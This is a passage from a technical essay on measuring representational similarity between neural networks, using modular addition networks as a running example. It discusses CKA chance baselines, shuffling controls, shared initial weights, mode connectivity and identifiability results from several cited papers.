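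However, symmetry does not explain why two networks have circles of the same frequency. Relabelling the numbers, as in the doubled copy of Nanda and colleagues' network, changes the frequencies but not the complete addition table. For a prime p, the table therefore favours no frequency over any other. In decimal text, by contrast, the counts favour periods 2, 5 and 10. If two networks trained on addition modulo 113 share more frequencies than expected by chance, something other than the complete table must be the cause. They may have trained on the same 30% of the table, which could favour some frequencies by accident.

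### When symmetry lowers the score

Regular inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart, and each neuron outputs the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information, because a linear decoder can still recover the input.

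But turning the neurons' preferred directions does change the dot products between hidden states. Suppose there are four inputs, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If each neuron prefers a different one of them, each input activates a single neuron, and the dot product of any two different inputs' hidden states is 0. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons, and the dot product for neighbouring inputs rises to 0.5. The CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these four inputs and about 0.94 on all directions. Using only four inputs therefore exaggerates the difference between the versions, even though a decoder can recover the same information from both.

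Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the dot products stay the same for all inputs only if the change rotates or reflects the hidden states. In modular addition, shifting every number by one rotates an ideal circle, so the dot products don't change. Doubling every number doesn't rotate the circle, which is why the doubled copy scores 0 against the original.

### What shuffling corrects, and what it leaves

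Random hidden states can have a similarity score well above 0. Suppose the hidden states of two networks are noise in 128 dimensions. The expected CKA is about 0.53 if we compare one state for each of the 113 sums, but only about 0.01 if we compare one state for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the chance score further.

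Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling the inputs of one network many times, so that the state for 8 may be paired with the other network's state for 51, and recomputing the score each time. They count observed scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores as 0 and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. A researcher who reports the best pair of layers must also search all the pairs after each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues applied this method to networks trained on images and text, most of the apparent convergence in measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

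Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all, which is too easy to pass when both networks form circles. For two networks with five equally strong circles each and p = 113, the average CKA after shuffling is 10/112, or about 0.09, the same as for networks with independently chosen frequencies. But only about 1% of shuffled scores exceed 0.12, while about 39% of pairs with independent frequencies score 0.2 or more. A researcher who relied on shuffling would find a significant relationship in all of those high-scoring pairs.

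The shuffled baseline is flawed because shuffling breaks up the circles found in real networks. For modular addition, a better baseline multiplies all the numbers in one network by a random number from 1 to p − 1, which keeps the circles. A score of 0.2 is not unusual against this baseline. Gröger and colleagues also mention that Cui and colleagues (2022) proposed using regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. That is harder to do here because the regularity of the sums is also what an addition network has to learn.

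### Fitting a helix to a few digits

With few inputs, even a perfect fit can be meaningless. Some researchers look for a helix in embeddings of digits, since a helix combines a circle with a straight line. In base b, each digit k gets the three values

cos(2πk/b), sin(2πk/b) and 2πk/b,

and the researcher finds the weighted sums of these values that come closest to the embeddings. R² measures how much of the variation in the embeddings the fit explains.

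In base 3, a helix gives each of the three digits three values, which form a 3-by-3 table H. Because the determinant of H is about 5.4, not 0, H has an inverse, and the weights H⁻¹X fit any table X of embeddings perfectly. R² is then 1 whether X comes from a trained network, an untrained one or a list of random numbers, even if the digits are in the wrong order. So a good helix fit in base 3 shows nothing about the network. The same is true in base 4 if the fit also includes a constant.

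In larger bases, shuffling the order of the digits gives a useful baseline. If we subtract the averages first, the mean R² over all possible orders in base b is exactly 3/(b − 1), whatever the embeddings are. This mean is 0.75 in base 5 and 0.33 in base 10, so an R² of 0.7 would be slightly below it in base 5 but well above it in base 10.

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, found that even simple networks can learn to add numbers far outside their training range, given a suitable input format and rule for carrying. For a small recurrent network of this kind, trained on three-digit sums in base 10, a helix fits the digit embeddings with an R² of 0.88, compared with an average of 0.33 when the digit order is shuffled. The correct order also fits better than shuffled orders in most bases from 3 to 9, though base 3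 provides no evidence either way.

The comparison shows that the embeddings reflect the order of the digits, but not that they form a helix. If the ten digits lay evenly spaced on a straight line, R² would be 1, because the third value alone would fit them perfectly, and the shuffled average would still be 0.33. A network could place the digits on a line by learning only how often each one leads to a carry. In a column with no incoming carry, 9 produces a carry with nine of the ten possible partners, 8 with eight, and so on down to 0 with none. To show that the circle matters, a researcher would have to compare the helix with a line alone, then change the circular part and see whether the network's answers change.

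### Controls for shared data

Researchers can rule out shared examples as the source of similarity by training two networks on different pairs. With p = 113, each network could train on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, as Nanda and colleagues' network did. The split should keep 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 together so that the two networks don't see the same problem in a different order. All the networks should have different initial weights, so that shared weights can't explain a match. If networks trained on the same 30% share more frequencies than networks trained on separate samples, the sample has influenced the geometry. Separate samples still come from the same addition table, so this control can't remove similarity that comes from the structure of addition itself.

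The split leaves about 5,100 pairs neither network has seen, or about 45 for each sum. Comparing hidden states on these pairs removes similarities that come from memorised examples, such as the perfect match between an adding network and an incomplete lookup table on the pairs the table stores. The baseline must use the same pairs because the choice of inputs affects the score.

Shuffled labels can serve as a control at two stages. At the comparison stage, researchers shuffle which input belongs to which hidden state without changing the networks. In Storan and colleagues' test of this kind on months, the circles predicted from word counts matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. The shuffled value is well above 0 because the researchers rotated the predictions to fit the embeddings as closely as possible, and with only twelve points,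 such a fit can be fairly close by chance.

Researchers can replace the answers to all the sums with random ones and train both networks on the same table. The networks share their inputs and answers, but there is no rule to learn, so they have to memorise the table. Any similarity between them must come from something other than a shared method of addition.

This similarity can be very high. If both networks map all pairs with the same answer to one point, and the 113 points are equally far apart, the CKA between the networks is 1, even though neither has learned to add. At a layer where memorising networks score this high, a high score between two adding networks is no evidence of a shared method. Researchers would have to compare an earlier layer, where the networks have not yet grouped the pairs by answer.

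## How much comes from the initial weights and the architecture?

Two networks that start from the same initial weights aren't independent, even if they are trained on different sums. They may match more closely than a similarity score can show. For example, entry 17 of the hidden state may have the same function in both networks, so that their hidden states match without any rotation. Networks can also be similar because they share an architecture, even before training.

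### Why a shared start can preserve the coordinates

The numbering of a network's neurons is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 17 and 40 before training, along with all their weights, training proceeds as before and produces the same network with those two neurons swapped. At the start, only the initial weights distinguish one neuron from another. If two networks have the same initial weights, neuron 17 in one therefore starts out matching neuron 17 in the other, as do all the other neurons, and they may still match after training.

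In separately initialized networks, the numberings are unrelated. Maiorca (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that such networks often hold similar structures in incompatible coordinates. Positions and axes depend on the initial weights, while the angles between related items tend to stay the same across networks. In modular addition, these angles match only if the networks use the same frequencies, in which case a rotation can align the two circles. Otherwise, we have to relabel the numbers, as with the doubled copy of Nanda and colleagues' network.

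If two networks start from the same weights, how similar their weights remain depends on how far training moves them. Suppose each network's total change is r times as large as its initial weights, and the two changes are at right angles to each other and to the initial weights. The cosine between the final weights is then 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.99 for r = 0.1, 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.1 for r = 3. If the networks start from separately drawn weights, the cosine is close to 0.

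Weight decay also erases the initial weights. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained addition networks with settings that, in the usual form of their optimizer, shrink every weight by 0.5% per step. After 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, decay alone would leave less than 1% of an initial weight. In such networks, shared initial weights can have a lasting effect only through the structures that training builds from them.

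### Straight lines between networks

One way to test whether two networks share coordinates is to average their weights. Suppose two addition networks place the numbers on the same circle in the same plane, but one network's circle is turned by 180 degrees. The CKA between their embeddings is 1, but averaging the embeddings puts every number at the centre, so the averaged network can't add.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this test to image classifiers. They trained two copies of each network from the same initial weights, with different example orders and different random alterations of the images. They then combined the copies' trained weights, W₁ and W₂, as αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for 30 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured the error of each resulting network. For every network except a small one that recognised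 handwritten digits, the error rose to the level of guessing between the two copies, so sharing the initial weights was not enough to keep it low.

The result changed when the copies also shared the beginning of their training. Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies separately. The barrier practically disappeared when they copied ResNet-20 after 3% of training, or the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. Giving the ResNet-20 copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the barrier didn't disappear just because the copies had less time to move apart. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the effect of shared early training with ResNet-20.

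There seems to be no published branching test on modular addition. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They independently trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and searched for a path of low error between them. Accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the whole path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. But the path may curve, and they caution against confusing it with a straight one.

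One conjecture is that all the low-error weights for this task form one connected region. If so, a curved path of low-error weights connects any two successful networks, including a network and its doubled copy, even though their circles have no frequency in common. Finding such a path would then not be evidence that two networks have similar hidden states.

A straight path is stronger evidence, but it doesn't guarantee shared frequencies either. Suppose one network has a circle of frequency 14 in one set of dimensions and neurons, another has a circle of frequency 35 in a different set, and each has zero weights in the set the other uses. If neither network adds constants to its neurons' inputs, any mixture of their weights contains both circuits at reduced strength. Both circuits give the right answer the highest logit, so the mixture does too. The error is therefore zero along the whole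 path, even though the CKA between the two circles is 0.

### Which frequencies survive

The effect of a shared start on the frequencies depends on how training selects them. Ding and colleagues studied addition modulo 59 with networks that concatenate the embeddings of a and b and pass them through two layers of 100 neurons. They measured each frequency's signal, the total squared strength of its waves in the embedding. A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at similar strength. With 128 dimensions, their signals typically differ from the average by about 9%. After training, three to five frequencies usually remained, and the signals of the others had fallen almost to zero.

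Ding and colleagues made ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the choice of training sums. Frequencies with stronger initial signals survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers directly made a frequency's initial signal much stronger than the rest, that frequency survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, the frequency rarely survived. This is good evidence that the strength of the initial signal affects whether a frequency survives.

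Frequencies whose signals shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. This accuracy means little unless the two groups were balanced, because if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none do is right 86% of the time.

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues removed all but two frequencies from the embedding before training. When they kept the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding, the network learned the task with just those two. When they kept two at random, the trained network had at least three circles, so training had restored at least one of the removed frequencies. The initial embedding therefore influences which frequencies the network ends up using but doesn't fully determine them.

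*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained how frequencies compete within individual neurons. Each neuron's input and output weights start as a mixture of all frequencies, each with a size, an input phase φ and an output phase ψ. The misalignment 2φ − ψ is zero when the output phase is double the input phase, the relation that Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. A frequency grows faster when it is already large and its misalignment is small, and training also reduces the misalignment. Small initial advantages therefore compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues prove this for small initial weights and neurons that square their input, and observe the same single-frequency pattern in trained networks with ordinary neurons.

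Frequencies can compete within each neuron without any being eliminated from the network as a whole. The main network in the study by He and colleagues had 512 neurons and was trained on addition modulo 23, and its neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. Ding and colleagues trained narrower networks with strong weight decay. When they trained without weight decay, the networks kept all their frequencies but failed to generalize.

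### What this predicts for shared and separate seeds

Two networks that start with the same weights and train on the same sums at every step will be identical, apart from rounding errors. An informative comparison of networks with the same initial weights therefore has to vary something else, such as the training sums.

Ding and colleagues' results suggest how much a shared embedding could matter. Suppose four of the 29 frequencies each have a 50% chance of surviving from a given embedding, and the other 25 each have an 8% chance. These made-up rates give four survivors on average. Two networks that start from this embedding then share an average of 4 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.08² = 1.16 frequencies. With separate embeddings, each frequency has an average chance of 4/29 of surviving in each network, so the networks share an average of 29 × (4/29)² ≈ 0.55. If each network has exactly four equally strong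 circles, the expected CKA is about 0.29 for the shared embedding and 0.14 for separate ones. Sharing the embedding would therefore about double the score, but most circles would still be unmatched.

Wide networks like He and colleagues' would contain every frequency even with separate seeds, so their CKA could be high without shared initial weights. The seed's effect would appear when comparing the networks neuron by neuron. Neuron 17, for example, should often end up with the same frequency in both networks if they start from the same weights, but only about one time in 11 if they have separate seeds.

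When two networks branch should also matter. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the gradients that shape the embedding peaked at around step 100 and were close to zero after step 1,000. Copies made after step 1,000 should keep the same circles even if they finish training on different sums. A branching experiment could check this by recording frequencies as well as error barriers.

The scale of the initial weights also has an effect, and the seed alone does not determine that scale. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that, with the same data and architecture, multiplying the initial weights by a constant moves networks between steady learning and grokking. On modular addition, grokking began at a multiplier of about 0.4. Two runs with the same seed but different multipliers are therefore not a clean test of what shared initial weights contribute.

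### Untrained language models can be more alike than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared untrained networks with trained ones. The main experiment used 14 language models from eight families. Each model read 800 reasoning problems, with 200 each from sets of math word problems, science questions, common misconceptions and everyday situations to complete. Usama and Chang recorded the hidden states at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer, and used linear CKA to compare them across all 91 pairs of models.

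The models' average CKA fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. The share of nearest neighbours that two models had in common also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes the models less similar.

The CKA values need their own chance baseline, because 800 inputs are few for such large hidden states. Some of these models have 4,096 entries per state, and two sets of random noise of that size would have an expected CKA of about 0.84. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance score should be lower, and shuffling the problems would show how much lower. The nearest-neighbour result is more convincing, because each problem's five neighbours come from 799 others and two models would share less than 1% of them by chance.

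The similarity of trained models also depended strongly on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear decoder could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and they treat this point as the decision. The average CKA was 0.875 before it and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. So the trained models were about as similar in their earlier layers as untrained models were overall, and the low average for trained models probably comes mainly from the later layers. The dividing point is only an indirect marker of the decision, since a decoder may detect that a problem is easy before the model has computed an answer.

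A decoder trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time when applied to another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The next experiment removed the directions that the decoder relied on, to test whether shared information affects the answers. This changed 1.5% of answers in a first test, which was limited because all 14 models had solved only five problems in common. It changed 5.5% in a larger test on problems that at least ten models had solved.

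The shared information about correctness therefore had little effect on the answers. The removed directions predicted whether a model would be right, not which answer it would give, and the rest of the shared geometry stayed in place, so this result doesn't show that similar geometry in general is unimportant.

None of these tasks was addition alone. The word problems come closest, and they reversed the overall pattern. Across all the problems, CKA was higher on those that few models solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), but on the word problems it was lower for hard ones (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble each other, though they acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. The different methods found on modular addition are a reason to be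 cautious about it.

### How an untrained transformer draws inputs together

A transformer's hidden states for different inputs can be somewhat similar even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 random sequences into an untrained 12-layer transformer. The cosine between the final hidden states for different sequences averaged 0.46. It was 0.25 with only the feedforward layers and about 0 with only the attention layers.

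The effect starts with the neurons because their outputs aren't centred on zero. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is a random number z with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs max(0, z). The average output is 1/√(2π) and the average squared output is 1/2. Two unrelated inputs have only the average in common, so the expected cosine between their states is

(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

Attention then strengthens the effect. An untrained attention layer weights all earlier tokens almost equally, so it roughly averages their states. Averaging over T tokens keeps the part their states share and divides the squared size of the individual parts by T. This raises the cosine to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Li and colleagues confirmed both values in simplified networks.

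The direction in which the states bunch together depends on the seed. Li and colleagues found that traces of this direction persist through training, and used them to identify a trained model's initial weights. Two models with the same initial weights may therefore share this direction in the same coordinates, even if they have learned different things.

This bunching can't by itself explain the high CKA between untrained models, because CKA subtracts the average state, which removes the part the states share. The near-uniform attention is a likely reason for the remaining similarity. If the last hidden state is roughly an average over the prompt, two prompts that share many words will have similar states in any untrained transformer.

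### The same baseline for addition

For a simple network that adds the embeddings of a and b, with p = 113 and 128 dimensions, the CKA between two untrained networks is about 0.53. Independent noise for each of the 12,769 pairs would score near zero, but here every state is the sum of two embeddings from a set of only 113. If X and Y contain the two networks' centred states for all pairs, then XᵀX is 2p times the same matrix computed from the centred embeddings alone, and the same holds for YᵀY and YᵀX. These factors cancel in the CKA formula, so the score on all pairs equals the score between the two sets of 113 random embeddings.

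If training then leaves each network with five equally strong circles at independent frequencies, the average CKA falls to about 0.09, so the networks are less similar than before training even though both have learned to add. Averaging the states for each sum averages out the embeddings of a and b, which leaves nothing to compare in the untrained networks.

A fitted decoder can also find circles in an untrained network. Ding and colleagues point out that, for any chosen frequency, a random embedding with at least p dimensions almost certainly has a linear projection that gives a perfect circle. Nanda and colleagues' network meets this condition, so finding a circle in it this way shows nothing about what it learned.

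### Controls for the start and the design

Researchers could separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data by training four kinds of network pairs, with the same or different initial weights and the same or different training sums. They would need separate seeds for the initial weights and the order of the examples. They would then compare the hidden states of each pair twice, once in the original coordinates and once with a measure that ignores rotation. If only the pairs with shared initial weights match in the original coordinates, the match comes from those weights.

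Keeping 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 on the same side of the train-test split leaves fewer distinct facts to learn from. When Tian and colleagues split the sums modulo 97 in half this way, their transformer failed to generalize in ten runs with different seeds and splits, although it had generalized from a random half. Researchers may therefore need to train on a larger share of the sums, and they should check accuracy on unseen sums before comparing geometry.

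Each trained pair also needs a baseline score from an untrained pair with the same architecture, inputs and layer. The untrained networks should share a seed only if the trained ones do. For networks with the same initial weights, the baseline is exactly 1, so training can't raise the score. For networks with separate seeds, researchers can report the gain, which is the trained score minus the baseline. A positive gain shows that training made the networks more alike by that measure. Two networks may have learned the same method even when the gain is negative. The gain is −0.25 for Usama and Chang's models and would average −0.44 for the addition networks above, even if both add angles on circles.

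The last control is to change the architecture. Networks of different shapes can't have identical initial weights, so similarity between two such networks, such as a transformer and a network without attention, can't come from a shared starting point. The architectures have to differ substantially. Usama and Chang's models came from eight families, but all were transformers. Any similarity that remains may still come from the addition table or from the last layer, which has to score the same 113 answers in both designs.

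## How much comes from the output directions?

Every network that adds modulo 113 ends by scoring the same 113 answers, usually with one output direction per answer. To get 3 + 5 right, it needs a final state h with

h · w₈ > h · w_c for every other answer c,

where w_c is the output direction for c. The same 112 inequalities apply to 1 + 7 and to every other pair that adds up to 8. If two states satisfy them, so does every state on the straight line between the two. The states for each answer therefore form a group, and flat boundaries separate it from all the other groups. Any two accurate networks of this kind sort the 12,769 pairs into the same 113 groups. A linear decoder can read the sum from the final state of either network, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

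This grouping alone can raise a similarity score. If two networks each put all pairs with the same sum at one random point in 128 dimensions, the average CKA over all pairs rises from the chance level of about 0.01 to 0.53, the value expected for 113 random states. But the inequalities do not determine how the groups are arranged relative to one another, so circles of different frequencies can all satisfy them.

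### Equal probabilities fix the part that the output reads

The final states have to match much more closely if two networks agree on all their probabilities as well as on the top answer. A network turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers A and B therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If two networks give the same probabilities on an input x, then

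(w_A − w_B) · h(x) = (w′_A − w′_B) · h′(x),

where the primes mark the second network. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this equation to show that the final states must match up to a linear map. Suppose the states have M entries. Choose M pairs of answers and put the differences between their output directions into the columns of two tables, L and L′. This gives Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), and if both tables have an inverse,

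h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ h′(x).

The same map works for every input, and the proof does not depend on how either network computed its final state. For example, the complete lookup table and the adding network have identical final states but compute them differently. So when two networks have equal probabilities, a perfect CCA score between their final states is no further evidence of a shared method. CKA can still be below 1, because the map may stretch some directions.

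The tables have an inverse only if the M differences point in independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 answers. Many language models have more than enough, since their states have a few thousand entries and their possible answers are tens of thousands of tokens. The network of Nanda and colleagues has too few, because its states have 128 entries and its 113 answers supply at most 112 independent differences.

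In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed both this condition and the requirement that the two networks have states of the same size. They proved that equal probabilities fix, up to an invertible linear map, only the part of the final state that affects the differences between logits. They call the number of dimensions in this part the effective complexity, and it is the same for any two networks with equal probabilities. For an ideal adder with five circles it is 10, two dimensions per circle. The other 118 dimensions of a 128-entry state can hold anything. For example, one network could have a circle for a in a plane that doesn't affect the logits, while the other has nothing there. Their full states would then not match, even though their outputs would be identical.

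### Nearly equal probabilities fix much less

Two trained networks never have exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the networks' final states. The KL divergence measures how close the probabilities are. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between them, weighted by the first network's probabilities, and is 0 when they agree exactly.

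Nielsen and colleagues start with a network whose output directions all have the same length. They construct a second network by swapping the positions of some answers, moving each answer's hidden states along with its output direction. Lengthening the output directions makes both networks give almost all the probability to the right answer, so they differ only in how they divide a tiny remainder among the wrong ones. In one example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

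The doubled copy is one such construction. Suppose p = 5, and one network places each sum s on a circle of frequency 1, while another places it on a circle of frequency 2, so that s sits where 2s sits in the first network. The two networks give an answer that is wrong by d logits of ρ cos(72°d) and ρ cos(144°d), respectively, where ρ sets the confidence. The table below is calculated from these formulas. Logit distance is the Euclidean distance between the two networks' logit vectors, averaged over inputs.

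| ρ | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.33 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 | 44.7 | 0 |

At ρ = 20, the two networks produce almost identical probabilities, but their final states show no similarity by this measure. The first network ranks an answer that is off by 1 among the best wrong answers and the second ranks it among the worst, but both give it a probability close to 0.

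Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in image classifiers that they trained with two-dimensional final states on ten categories. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), with a mean canonical correlation of 0.55 between them. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities weren't close. The result therefore shows only that networks with nearly equal test loss can arrange the same categories differently, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. On a simpler artificial task, wider networks had more similar final states, so training may avoid some of the arrangements that the theorem allows.

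A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a small logit distance does guarantee similar final states. If the states have m entries and the logit distance is D, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits in the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. For the two circles with p = 5, m is 2, μ is 1.25ρ² and D² is 5ρ², so the right-hand side is −1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Making the networks more confident doesn't help, because D² and μ grow together.

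They tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher, either by minimising KL divergence or by matching its logits. On an artificial task with seven labels, all the students reached 99.9% accuracy, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL-trained students and 0.999 for those that matched logits. In a test on bird images, decoders recovered attributes such as crest colour much better from students that had matched the logits. A decoder applied to a KL-trained student did only slightly better than guessing.

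A researcher who finds similar final states in two adders should therefore compare their logits first, including those for wrong answers. If the logits are close, the states must be similar in the part that the output layer uses. In ideal adders with equally strong circles and output directions on the same circles, the CKA between the two tables of logits equals the CKA between the final states. These theorems cover only the last hidden state, and the 2025 paper describes the same question for earlier layers as an open problem.

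### Four routes to one number

A researcher can also remove the output directions from the hidden states and check whether any similarity remains. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single model, Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images. The study uses additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, each presented both as text and as an image. This gives four conditions, and the model can reach the same result, such as 52, in all of them.

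They recorded the 3,840-entry hidden state at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. For each condition, they used interchange interventions to search for a small set of directions that controls the answer. Copying the coordinates along these directions from a run that computes 52 into another run should make the model write 52. They tried three set sizes and chose 22 directions, the smallest that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 directions in every condition. Swapping these 22 coordinates produced the complete new answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the condition.

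Next, they used the directions learned in one condition to change answers in a second. They scaled the results so that 0% is the effect of random directions and 100% is the effect of directions learned in the second condition. Direct reuse recovered 53.2% of the effect between text and images with the operation unchanged, and 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same format.

The directions for text and images therefore only partly coincide, although the changes between numbers have a similar shape. To test this, Juan and colleagues took the change from one number to another in the first condition, rotated it, and applied it in the second. They fitted a single rotation for all numbers and tested it on expressions they hadn't used for fitting:

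| Change applied in the other format | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Directions reused as they are | 53.2% |
| Rotated | 71.8% |
| Rotated and rescaled by one factor | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |
| Rescaled without rotation | 0.6% |

The scale factor from text to images was about 0.65, so the same change in number changed the hidden state less when the input was an image. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than a rotation with a single scale factor, which is good evidence that the distances between numbers have nearly the same pattern in both formats. CKA alone couldn't have distinguished shared directions from rotated ones.

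### What remains outside the readout

In all four conditions, Gemma is about to write the same digit, which could explain the match. Gemma writes 52 as a 5 followed by a 2, and it has one output direction for each of the ten digits. These directions span nine dimensions once their average is subtracted. Juan and colleagues used them to split each set of 22 directions into 9 that contain all of its overlap with the digit directions and 13 at right angles to every digit direction.

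Only about 10% of the 22-dimensional subspace, measured by squared length, lies along the digit directions, but the swaps depend on this part. Removing it lowered their success rate from 69–86% to less than 1%, whereas removing nine random dimensions left it at 34–79%.

The remaining 13 dimensions still represented the number. Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation, a scale and an offset between conditions on 80 of the 100 values, then used them to identify the other 20. The nearest candidate was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Random sets of 13 directions that also avoided the digit directions reached 38.3%. Much of the structure is therefore spread through the hidden state, but it is more concentrated in the learned directions. The fit did not use the 20 test values, but the earlier search for the 22 directions did.

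To find out what the 13 dimensions do, the researchers combined parts of two runs. For example, they took the 9 readout coordinates from a run that computes 52 and the other 13 coordinates from a run that computes 57. The model still wrote the first digit, 5, with an average probability of 0.965. When the researchers supplied the first digit and let the model continue, its top choice in 77.6% of cases was the second digit of the number whose run supplied the 13 coordinates, which is 7 in this example. When they instead used the 13 coordinates of an unrelated number with the same first digit, that second digit had an average probability of only 0.02.

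This rules out the current digit as the whole explanation for the shared geometry. It doesn't rule out the output directions, because the 13 dimensions also affect the next digit, and the model has to write the same next digit in all four conditions. Juan and colleagues also gave the model a task without arithmetic, repeating a number such as 43. With one example per number, rotations fitted between repeating and arithmetic identified the right number 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% between two arithmetic conditions. The correlation of distances, which involves no fitting, was higher between arithmetic conditions (0.63) than between repeating and arithmetic (0.52). So the geometry seems to represent a number that the model is going to write, and it provides little evidence about how the model obtained that number.

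The experiment also compares four conditions within a single network. The conditions share all the layers after layer 43 and the same output directions, so training pushes their results toward forms that those layers can use. Two separately trained adders share no layers, and a researcher usually could not reuse directions from one in the other without rotating them. Repeating the experiment with Ministral-3-14B gave similar geometry, but this too was a comparison within one model. The learned directions identified 93% of unseen values, compared with 72% for random directions, but controlled the model's complete answers in only 30 to 40% of cases.

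### Removing the readout from a small adder

Removing the digit directions eliminated at most 9 of Gemma's 3,840 dimensions. In a network with p = 113 and 128-entry states, the differences between output directions can span 112 dimensions, so removing all of them may leave only 16. Similarity would then probably fall whatever its source. For random states, one per sum, the expected CKA would fall from 0.53 to about 0.12. A drop of this size would not by itself show that the similarity came from the output directions, so researchers would need to compare it with the drop after removing 112 random dimensions.

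The count of 112 is also misleading for a network that uses five circles. Its logits depend mainly on ten dimensions, but small irregularities in the trained weights can make the output directions spread faintly into all the others. An exact count, such as the effective complexity, counts these faint directions the same as the strong ones. Researchers can instead rank hidden-state directions by how much of the logit variance they explain, and remove the smallest set that is enough for full accuracy. To confirm the choice, they need to check that the network still adds correctly when only these directions remain, and that its accuracy falls to chance without them.

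At the final layer, even this more careful removal may leave nothing worth comparing. If an ideal adder's final state consists of five circles for the sum, the ten directions that the output uses contain all of it. Gemma has to prepare a second digit while it outputs the first, but a modular adder outputs only one token, so its final state needs no information about later tokens.

The layer of neurons before it is more informative. In Nanda and colleagues' design, the neurons' 512 outputs reach the logits through two linear steps, so a researcher can calculate which combinations of neurons affect the logits. In an ideal Pizza network whose neurons have evenly spread preferred directions, each neuron outputs max(0, x), where x is the midpoint's coordinate in the neuron's preferred direction. This equals x/2 + |x|/2. The first term is a wave in a plus a wave in b. The second contains one part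 that depends only on a − b and another that varies with a + b. When the network adds up its neurons' outputs, everything cancels except the part that varies with a + b, which reaches the logits.

From these formulas, the part that the output reads makes up about 13% of the variance in the neurons' outputs. The waves in a and b make up about 74%, and the part that depends on the difference about 11%. Removing the readout therefore takes two dimensions per circle and leaves about 87% of the variance:

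| What is removed | Dimensions removed | What is left in an ideal five-circle Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| All answer differences, final state | up to 112 of 128 | as few as 16 dimensions, with no circle for the sum |
| Directions in effective use, final state | 10 of 128 | 118 dimensions, with no circle for the sum |
| Directions in effective use, neurons | 10 of 512 | about 87% of the variance |

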